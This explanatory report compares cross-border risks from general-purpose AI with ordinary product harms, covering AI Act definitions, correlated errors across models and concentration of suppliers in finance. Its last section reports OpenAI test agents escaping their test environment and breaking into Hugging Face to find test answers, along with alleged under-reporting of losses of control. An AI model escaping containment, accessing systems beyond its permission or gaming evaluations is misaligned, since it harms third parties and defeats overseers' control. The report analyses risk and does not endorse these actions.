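# Cross-border risks from general-purpose AI: how their causes and timing differ from product harms

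## What general-purpose AI, product harm and cross-border risk mean

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing computer code or answering a question about a rash. Earlier AI systems usually did only one. A few large companies develop the most capable models, and firms in many countries build products on them. A fault or misuse can hurt people who have dealt with neither the developers nor those firms. Courts and regulators already handle harm from technologies such as cars, drugs and medical devices through the law of defective products. How far that law fits general-purpose AI depends first on what the terms mean.

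### From the model to the people it affects

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5, made by the US company OpenAI, is a model, a trained program that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, uses the same distinction. According to *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

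A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks because of how it is trained. The developer of a task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applications, starts with the task and with examples whose right answers are known. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of language models instead hide words in enormous quantities of text and train the model to fill the gaps. The model learns an internal representation of words, which can then be used for tasks that nobody trained it to do. Another firm can train the finished model a little further on its own data, a step called fine-tuning, without knowing how the original developer built it. The original developer can also build the model without knowing what the other firm will use it for.

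The legal definition in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act is based on this generality. A general-purpose AI model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and other firms must be able to integrate it into a variety of systems. The definition applies regardless of how the model's maker puts it on the market. The same article defines the main roles. A provider develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, for money or for free. A downstream provider builds an AI model, often someone else's, into a system of its own. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

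*AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a health app that draws on at least four participants, not counting suppliers of computing power. One organisation trains a large language model, and an app developer fine-tunes it. If a clinic then offers the app to its patients, the clinic is the deployer and the patients are users. There may also be affected third parties, who never used the system themselves, such as a relative who follows advice the patient passed on or, in the case of hiring software, an applicant whom the software rejects. They have no contract with anyone in the chain and usually don't know who is in it.

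The AI supply "chain" is a network more than a line. One company can supply another in one relationship and depend on it in another, and user data often flows back to improve the models upstream. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped part of this network in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Starting from 36 large model providers, they used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to record who supplies, finances, owns or works with whom. They found about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after dropping those that appear only rarely. The count leaves out private deals and is most complete around the big providers.

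No single participant sees how the whole system is built and used. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a developer adds safety filters and company knowledge, and users personalise it as they go. Each can generally inspect and control only its own part. The AI Act partly addresses this by allowing the role of provider to pass to another firm. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a downstream firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk now counts as the provider of that system, and the initial provider must cooperate with it. This rule assigns the compliance work, but it does not give the original developer advance knowledge of the new use's effects.

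### A faulty glucose sensor

Product harm is injury or loss to identifiable victims, caused by a defect in one kind of product that was used roughly as its maker intended. A recent medical-device case has nearly all of these features.

Many people with diabetes wear a small sensor that measures their glucose continuously. On 24 November 2025 the US manufacturer Abbott (2025) announced that internal tests had found that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could show falsely low glucose levels. A wearer who trusts such readings for long enough may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin, and become seriously ill or die. Abbott traced the fault to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and the company estimated that roughly half had already expired or been used. It set up a website where wearers could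 check whether their sensor was affected by entering its serial number, and offered free replacements. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, later put the recall in its most serious class. By 7 January 2026, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

Almost everything that product law takes for granted was present. The sensor's stated use is to replace blood tests when people aged four and over decide on their diabetes treatment, so those who relied on it for that were using it as the maker intended. It was plainly defective because it misreported glucose, and measuring glucose is its only job. Courts need a finer test when the complaint concerns a product's design. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that the dominant test in the United States weighs risk against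 utility, so the existence of a feasible, less risky design is itself evidence of a defect; some jurisdictions also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The causal chain ran from sensor to reading to treatment decision to injury. The treatment decision was a human choice, but a predictable one that the device exists to inform. Serial numbers connect wearers to the production line. The maker could stop the harm because it knew which units were bad and could tell people to throw them away.

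General-purpose AI challenges the first of these assumptions. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is whatever use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. That definition works for a sensor, but *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that where a system's capabilities keep changing, a fixed intended use loses its meaning, and so does the line between use and misuse on which liability rules rely. Wang and colleagues argue that many uses of a general-purpose model are also hard or impossible to foresee, and that courts are generally reluctant to hold the maker of a general tool responsible for what others do with it, such as a telephone manufacturer for a crime arranged by phone.

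Recall also works differently for AI systems. The Act counts disabling an AI system as a recall, which a provider can do fairly easily when the model runs on its own servers. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) for anyone to download, and cannot get the copies back.

However, the sensor case was both an ordinary product harm, caused by one faulty production line, and a cross-border harm. At the time of its announcement, Abbott had counted 736 severe adverse events worldwide, but only 57 of them, and none of the seven deaths, occurred in the United States. The recall was also incomplete, because about half the American sensors could no longer be recovered when the notice went out.

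### Three ways for harm to cross a border

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) defines cross-border AI harms as those whose impact, scale or causal chain extends beyond one state's territory and involves people or interests in several jurisdictions. This definition combines three properties that are better kept separate. A harm may occur outside the country where the act or fault took place, it may have causes in several countries, or it may be impossible for any single state to contain, wherever it began. A case can have one of these properties without the others, as two of Tran's examples show.

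An Australian regional mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The harm crossed a border, since an American company's product had damaged a reputation in Australia. Its causes were fairly concentrated, because OpenAI had both developed the model and run the chat service. The harm was also small, affecting one man's reputation, and well within a single state's power to remedy if its courts accepted the case. The claim never went ahead, but Tran finds that it raises many complicated legal questions, including who is responsible for a statement that reaches the public through an AI system, which country's courts may hear the dispute and whose law applies.

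In Tran's other example, a hypothetical one, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical advice chatbot on an openly available model from a US company, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and the chatbot gives out wrong health information. If the patients live in the firm's own country, there may be no injury abroad, even though the causes may span two continents. Tran considers the local firm's responsibility relatively clear but the foreign developer's unsettled.

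The sense in which this harm is cross-border depends on where the error came from. If the local firm introduced it by fine-tuning on bad data, the case is close to domestic. If the error was in the original model, a fault in an American model has hurt patients in Asia, and other chatbots built on that model may be making the same error elsewhere. The national regulator could shut down the local service either way, but it could not correct the model. The cause may be hard to find because the system combines contributions from several firms.

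Harm that no state can contain alone is the most serious kind on Tran's list, and the least documented. Tran's examples include military AI that starts or escalates a conflict, and slow damage to the environment or to public information. Tran accepts that the likelihood and causal pathways of such catastrophes are disputed. The category seems to need a qualification, since a state may be unable to contain a harm either because the harm is too large for its institutions or because the means of stopping it are in another country. For example, a national regulator can be unable to stop misuse of a downloadable model hosted on foreign servers, even when that misuse is not catastrophic.

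Legislators have so far found it easiest to count the places where harm occurs. The AI Act's term "widespread infringement" covers an unlawful act that harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the responsible provider or deployer is established. It also covers the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at once. The definition would not cover the case of a European mayor in the Australian's position, because damage to one person's reputation does not harm collective interests. It would also exclude chatbot harm that has causes abroad but victims in only one country.

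### Large-scale, catastrophic, systemic

Whether a harm crosses a border is independent of its size. A faulty credit-scoring tool used by every bank in one country could wrong millions of people without affecting anyone abroad, while the mayor's case crossed a border but affected few people. "Large-scale" refers to how many people or how much property a harm touches, and "catastrophic" refers to how severe and irreparable the loss is. "Systemic" has at least three meanings in current use.

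The oldest meaning of "systemic risk" comes from finance. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, takes it from the economists Kaufman and Scott, who define it as the risk that a whole system breaks down and not just some of its parts. The sign of this risk is that most of the parts move together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, such as disruption of labour markets, and notes that the EU uses it differently.

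Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Borders are not part of the definition, although a risk to a market of 27 countries will usually cross some. Harm can also cross borders without counting as a systemic risk. If thousands of firms built medical chatbots on the same flawed, older model of modest ability, the damage could be widespread but fall outside the definition's wording, because nothing about it is specific to the most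 advanced models.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes, lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. According to the recital, the risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise at any point in its life. They also depend on the model's autonomy, its access to tools, and whether users can remove its safeguards. The last example is the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This is close to the financial meaning of systemic risk, but most of the other examples are not. Carey objects to this breadth because financial systemic risk arises from connections inside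 the financial system and has a well-documented history, including the 2008 crisis, while the AI Act extends the term to a model's effects on society, many of which are diffuse and still speculative.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Whether a system is high-risk, and therefore which duties apply, depends mainly on what it does and where. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. This approach is deliberately close to product law, since the Act grew out of the EU's framework for product safety, as Carey points out.

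A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its provider has more general duties. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) lists them. Providers must keep technical documentation, give downstream firms the information they need to comply, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, as the EU defines it, must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. The main criterion is the amount of computation used in training, for which the Act set a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the Commission can also designate a model below that figure. The rules for models and the rules for high-risk uses can both apply to one product, such as recruitment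 software built on a general-purpose model. The rules for models have applied since August 2025, but those for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery or medical devices.

Critics object to this arrangement for opposite reasons. Wang and colleagues think that rules aimed at models are broad but shallow, because computing power and model size are poor measures of the harm a particular use might do. They would mostly regulate applications and their consequences instead. Carey worries about the gap between the two regimes, because a system that turns a systemic risk into actual harm may escape proper oversight if its use is not on the high-risk list. Both have a point. Regulators can use a rule about recruitment software to deal with unfair rejections, but not to repair a flaw that the software shares with a tutoring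 app and a medical chatbot. They may be able to address that flaw through a rule about the model, but the people applying that rule will know little about why an applicant was rejected.

### The claim about chains, complexity and time

These arguments rest on the factual claim that cross-border risks from general-purpose AI differ from product harms in their causal chains, complexity and timing. Tran states this strongly, arguing that liability law presupposes fairly stable technology, traceable causes and identifiable responsible people, and that AI undermines all three assumptions. In mature fields such as healthcare or personal property damage, risks cluster within a narrow range of complexity and response time, while risks from general-purpose AI span the full range of both and shift as the systems change.

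The cases so far support the claim unevenly. One company's system produced a false statement about the mayor, which harmed him as soon as somebody read it. That causal chain was, if anything, shorter than the one behind the sensor injuries, and only the law was complicated. The glucose sensors hurt people in several countries, but the maker could still find the production line and warn the wearers. Crossing a border does not by itself make a harm hard to trace or slow to appear. Ordinary products can also cause slow, widespread harm, as asbestos did over decades in many countries. The medical chatbot is better evidence for Tran's claim, because the fault may lie in a component that many unrelated products share. If general-purpose AI does differ from ordinary products, the difference has to start with that shared component.

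## How one model's fault can reach many sectors at once

Suppose that a general-purpose model sometimes misreads negations in long documents, taking "no sign of an allergy" to mean "sign of an allergy". Every step in this invented example is ordinary. The developer's tests miss the flaw because it appears only in certain kinds of sentence. One firm then fine-tunes the model on medical notes, a second on insurance claims and a third on contracts. This training changes how the model writes and what it knows about each field, but the flaw remains unless a firm's own examples happen to expose it. Hospitals, insurers and law offices buy these products. A hospital finds a wrong entry in a patient's record, an insurer refuses a valid claim, and a law office overlooks an exclusion clause. Each treats the mistake as its own problem, and nobody has a reason to compare the three.

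According to Tran, errors in a base model spread both down through successive layers of adaptation and across to unrelated applications. *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, had similarly argued that applications often inherit the risks of the model they are built on, so one model's shortcomings could reach thousands of systems worldwide.

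The flaw can also spread to models that weren't built on the original. People publish the faulty summaries online, where other developers collect them as training text, or a developer deliberately trains a new model to imitate an existing one's answers, a technique called distillation. Tran points out that reusing model outputs like this can carry risks into countries with strong oversight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write and test software, lists further links between competing companies. These companies train on overlapping public text, derive models from common bases and evaluate them against the same tests, so they may miss the same flaws.

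A customer who changes supplier may therefore get the same flaw again. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) distinguish the failure of one widely adopted model from the failure of several models together. A single model's failure is dangerous because it can affect so many users at once. Whether several models fail together has to be measured.

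### What a shared component does to the odds

Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component. Imagine ten services in ten sectors, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least k of n services fail in the same month is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

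where p is each service's monthly chance of failure and C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j services out of n. For five or more out of ten, the result is about 2.4 in 100 million months.

Now let a tenth of each service's risk come from a model that all ten share. The model fails with a probability s of 0.1% a month and takes every service down with it. To keep each service's total risk at 1%, the chance of a failure from its own causes must be r = (p − s)/(1 − s), or about 0.9%. The formula becomes

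P(at least k) = s + (1 − s) · Σ C(n, j) · rʲ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

The second term is tiny for five or more failures, so the answer is almost exactly s. All ten services fail together about once in 1,000 months.

| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk from a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a month | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Months with at least one failure | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Months with five or more failures | 2.4 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

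Large joint failures have become about 40,000 times more frequent, but the average number of failures has not changed, so a regulator who only counted failures would see no deterioration. Months with any failure are slightly rarer because some failures now coincide.

The calculation assumes that the services' own faults are independent, that the probabilities stay constant, and that a failure of the model always disables all ten services. The last assumption is the least realistic, since the negation flaw would harm only services that process the wrong kind of sentence, and some of those would catch it. Relaxing it still leaves a risk of widespread failure. If local checks gave each service an independent 50% chance of escaping, all ten would fail together only about once in a million months, but five or more would fail together about once in 1,600 months.

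### Algorithmic monoculture

The worry about shared components comes from agriculture, where a single pathogen can destroy a region planted with one crop. Computer security researchers applied the comparison to networks of identical machines. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, extend it to decisions. They define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and show that it can do damage even when the algorithm works well.

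In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order and taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or use a more accurate algorithm that is also available to its competitor. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the second name on the same list. Ranking the remaining candidates independently would correct some of the algorithm's mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other does, although both would hire better people if neither used it.

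*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the welfare loss from monoculture in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But because this result concerns total welfare, the same applicants can still be rejected everywhere while the market fills its jobs nearly as well as before.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied how often every decision-maker fails the same person. They widened the term "monoculture" to include systems that are only similar in construction. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that decision-makers who share training data or a base model will tend to fail the same people. To test it, they divided the observed rate at which people fail with every decision-maker by the rate expected if failures were independent. On three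 datasets commonly used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio, while sharing a base model gave mixed results.

### Do different companies' models fail together?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the broadest measurement, covering more than 350 models. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer, counting only questions both got wrong so that shared competence would not look like shared error. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models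 from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of their joint errors.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a labour market in which up to 20 firms ranked real CVs for the same job and each interviewed its top quarter. When every firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants received no interview from any of the 20. If the firms had ranked people independently, the share would have been about 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap may not all be due to error.

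Correlations between pairs of models are a poor guide to whether a whole market will fail at once. In the ten-service example, the correlation between any two services is only about 0.1, which looks harmless. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model fails, and measured that rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Chen attributes the excess to a "common-mode atom", a lump of probability in which all the models fail together, which corresponds to s in the calculation above. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, but the pattern recurred on programming tasks, where all the models failed 7.9% of the time.

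Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the same dependence by estimating how many independent votes a group of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The effective number of independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation of their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

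The most serious challenge to these studies is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) by Jo, Garg and Raghavan, two of whom had worked on the papers by Kim and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Raghavan. Jo and colleagues point out that separate models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they reanalysed the data of Kim and colleagues, allowing for how hard each question was and how attractive each wrong answer was, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

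But Jo and colleagues also found that this correction can hide a real monoculture. It infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design, the correlation vanished, and it returned as they added other companies' models. They could not determine which explanation was right. Kohli's study helps somewhat because it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, and at most about a third on any dataset. However, the sentences people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for a model.

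Ten services that give the same wrong advice do the same damage to the people affected whether the cause is shared training text or a hard question. The cause does affect the remedy, because replacing a shared component does not help with questions that are hard for every available model. These are also only test results, and nobody can convert a rate of joint errors on mathematics problems into a rate of joint failures in hospitals and banks.

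### Adaptation, checks and a choice of suppliers

The opposing view is that real services differ from one another more than bare models do in tests. Firms adapt the model to their own work, check its answers and can choose among suppliers, and each of these should weaken the correlation.

The best evidence on adaptation is a mixed result from Bommasani and colleagues, who compared two ways of fitting a base model to a task. Linear probing freezes the model and trains only a simple final layer on top, while fine-tuning also changes the model's own weights. Fine-tuned systems failed the same people less consistently, for both images and text, so deeper adaptation appears to reduce shared failures. However, the experiments used the early models CLIP and RoBERTa, and many firms today only write instructions for a model that runs on the supplier's servers, which changes the model less than either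 method.

A choice of suppliers also helps. The nine models in Kohli's study had error rates between 28% and 36%. Nine services sharing one of these models would all be wrong on about a third of the items, but if each used a different model, they would all be wrong on 5%, still far more than if their errors were independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, one software team reduced average failures from about 387 to 131 by taking a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program. Another team found that mixing models gave less than half the gain expected from independent errors, and that the gain depended heavily on which models it mixed.

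The supplier's name is a poor guide to that choice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, asking how often both accept the same false claim. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity, which would raise joint acceptance to 4.2%. The correlation between models from different families was 0.26, which would still give 3.3%. In the experiments, choosing a less correlated partner did not reliably produce even this modest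 gain, because that partner could also be less accurate. Joint acceptance fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the same method of reading activity, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that sets of models selected for diversity repeated the same wrong answer only slightly less often than equally capable sets, and the difference could be zero.

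Shared errors also limit what a firm gains by having one model check another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed some correct answers that individual models had given. Checking against an outside source, such as a laboratory result or the text of a statute, does not depend on the models' agreement. A human reviewer may also be more independent than a second model. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that on a text-reading task, the models it tested agreed with one another several times more than with human readers.

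### A few suppliers in finance

Financial authorities have done more than most to find out which AI suppliers firms depend on. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of surveyed firms already used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% two years earlier. The top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Firms therefore relied less heavily on a few model providers than on a few cloud providers. But the model figure may understate their shared risk if competing models make the same mistakes.

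The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, covered 19 jurisdictions in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It observed that some global technology companies now supply both models and computing infrastructure, so a bank that buys the two separately may still depend on one company. Few authorities collected data on whether AI leads firms to act alike in markets. However, financial institutions seemed to have made little use of generative AI in critical functions so far, and new suppliers of open-weight models had entered the market.

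The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* for February 2026 record that firms often have little insight into a model's design and little control over updates, which suppliers may make at short notice. The June minutes attribute concentration to how companies provide AI, particularly models and computing power, where there are few alternatives. The evidence for this was thin, as it came from a survey within the workshop leaders' professional network. UK Finance, the banking trade body, noted that a supplier could disrupt many firms at once by shutting down a shared service as a precaution, even if the model had no fault.

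Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, raised frontier AI with the G20's finance ministers in August (Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). Bailey told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, research published by the European Central Bank in November found that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. This is the spread across unrelated applications that Tran describes, but within a single sector.

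Supervision has moved more slowly. Britain has a Critical Third Parties regime for companies that supply key infrastructure to the financial system. In April 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the regime by the end of the year (The Star, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

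### The CrowdStrike test

Tran claims that this differs in kind from earlier shared technology. Cloud services also cross borders, but through identifiable providers, contracts and data centres in known places. A base model becomes part of a growing range of other systems, and its errors are hard to locate, technically or legally.

Ordinary software can also carry one fault into many sectors at once, and faster than most flaws in a model would spread. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed treatment and banks lost services in many countries on the same day.

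The CrowdStrike failure does fit Tran's description of older technology in another respect. One company caused it, knew its customers, and withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, although technicians had to repair many machines by hand. But some ordinary software is harder to trace. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe security hole in Log4j, a free logging tool that volunteers maintained and programmers had built into a great many products. Many firms did not know they were running it and had no contract with the people who wrote it. Tran's account of how errors spread down and across fits Log4j nearly as well as it fits an open-weight model.

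Some AI service failures are cloud failures. When a hosted model stops responding, every service that relies on it stops too, and everyone notices. AI failures differ from cloud failures when the model keeps running but gives wrong answers. These errors are harder to notice because a mistaken summary looks like a correct one, so the negation flaw could go on doing harm in three sectors for months.

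Repairing a model also differs from repairing Log4j, whose maintainers could correct the code and publish a new version. A flaw in a model has no single faulty line, and retraining the base model does not repair the copies that other firms have already fine-tuned. Each firm has to fine-tune the new version itself, and may not know that it needs to.

The best-supported difference is in how much protection a second supplier gives. On the day of the CrowdStrike failure, computers with a competitor's security software kept working, so a hospital that had split its machines evenly between two suppliers would have lost only half of them. Splitting work between two language models also protects against an outage, but it protects much less against a wrong answer, because the second model will often make the same mistake.

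## Causal chains that run through users, AI agents and institutions

A general-purpose model can contribute to harm without making a mistake. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a letter in flawless Portuguese demanding payment of an overdue invoice, and a company in Brazil receives the letter and pays a bill it does not owe. The letter is what the user asked for, so a tester checking it would find nothing to correct.

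Deliberate misuse of this kind can cause harm even when the model has no defect like the one in Abbott's glucose sensors. So can unintended action by an AI agent, a program that uses a model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Harm can also have structural causes, meaning that competition or widespread adoption produces a result nobody chose.

### Accident, misuse and structure

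By 2019, most writers on AI risk divided it into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories tend to cover only the last step of a causal chain, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. They added a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation affects the technology.

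Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a well-known account of the outbreak of the First World War as an illustration. European railway schedules were so interlocked that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped to start the war and widen it. Historians still dispute how much they mattered. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example, better data analysis lets one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second state then has a reason to strike first in a crisis, which could lead to a nuclear war even if neither side used AI in the fighting.

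Each perspective leads to a different remedy. People who worry about misuse want to change a malicious person's motives or access, and people who worry about accidents want more careful or more competent engineers. People who take the structural perspective assume that, in many situations, changing one party's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of unintended action by AI agents began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. The company had left out some of the safeguards it uses in public products so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing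 AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had detected the attack. It had removed the intruders, called in outside investigators and informed law enforcement. Its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to court filings described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

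On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. A week later it added that they had also used four accounts on four other online services. Sources differ on who noticed the activity first. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered it internally. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both could be true if OpenAI's team found the activity in its own records after that warning. In either version, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its systems.

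The incident soon involved several jurisdictions. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and Hugging Face is a French-American company headquartered in New York. OpenAI also informed the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models in the EU (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups published technical reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). Pennsylvania joined a coalition seeking more information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

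It is less clear how far the harm itself crossed borders, because OpenAI did not name the four other services or their countries. Other incidents provide better evidence, such as California's allegation that OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

Product law fits this chain badly. Hugging Face was not harmed by something it had bought, the prototype was not on the market, and skill at hacking was what OpenAI had set out to measure. The agents' readiness to break in for test answers could be called a design defect, but a court would have no buyer's expectations or instructions for use to judge it against. A closer parallel is a chemical leak, which harms a factory's neighbours because of how the company runs the site, regardless of what it sells. California accordingly sued over unfair business practices and public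 nuisance (interference with rights that a whole community shares).

### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers have two standard ways of drawing a causal chain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces their first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure at an American nuclear power station.

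An event tree starts from a first event and branches forward. For the Hugging Face incident, the first event could be an agent's attempt to leave the test environment. The attempt fails or succeeds. If it succeeds, OpenAI notices at once or it doesn't. If OpenAI doesn't notice, the defences of the agent's next target hold or fail. The analyst estimates the probability of each branch, given everything that has already happened, and multiplies the probabilities along each path to find how likely its outcome is. Most paths end harmlessly. Some end in places the real agents never went, such as a hospital's network, so the method helps analysts ask what else might have happened.

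A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes through "and" and "or" gates. Suppose the harm is that OpenAI's agents read Hugging Face's customer data. Directly beneath it is an "and" gate with three inputs: the agents left the test environment, OpenAI did not stop them in time, and Hugging Face's systems had a weakness the agents could use. Preventing any one of these would have prevented the harm. Beneath "OpenAI did not stop them in time" there might be an "or" gate, because either a missing alarm or an ignored one would have been enough. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are sufficient for the harm.

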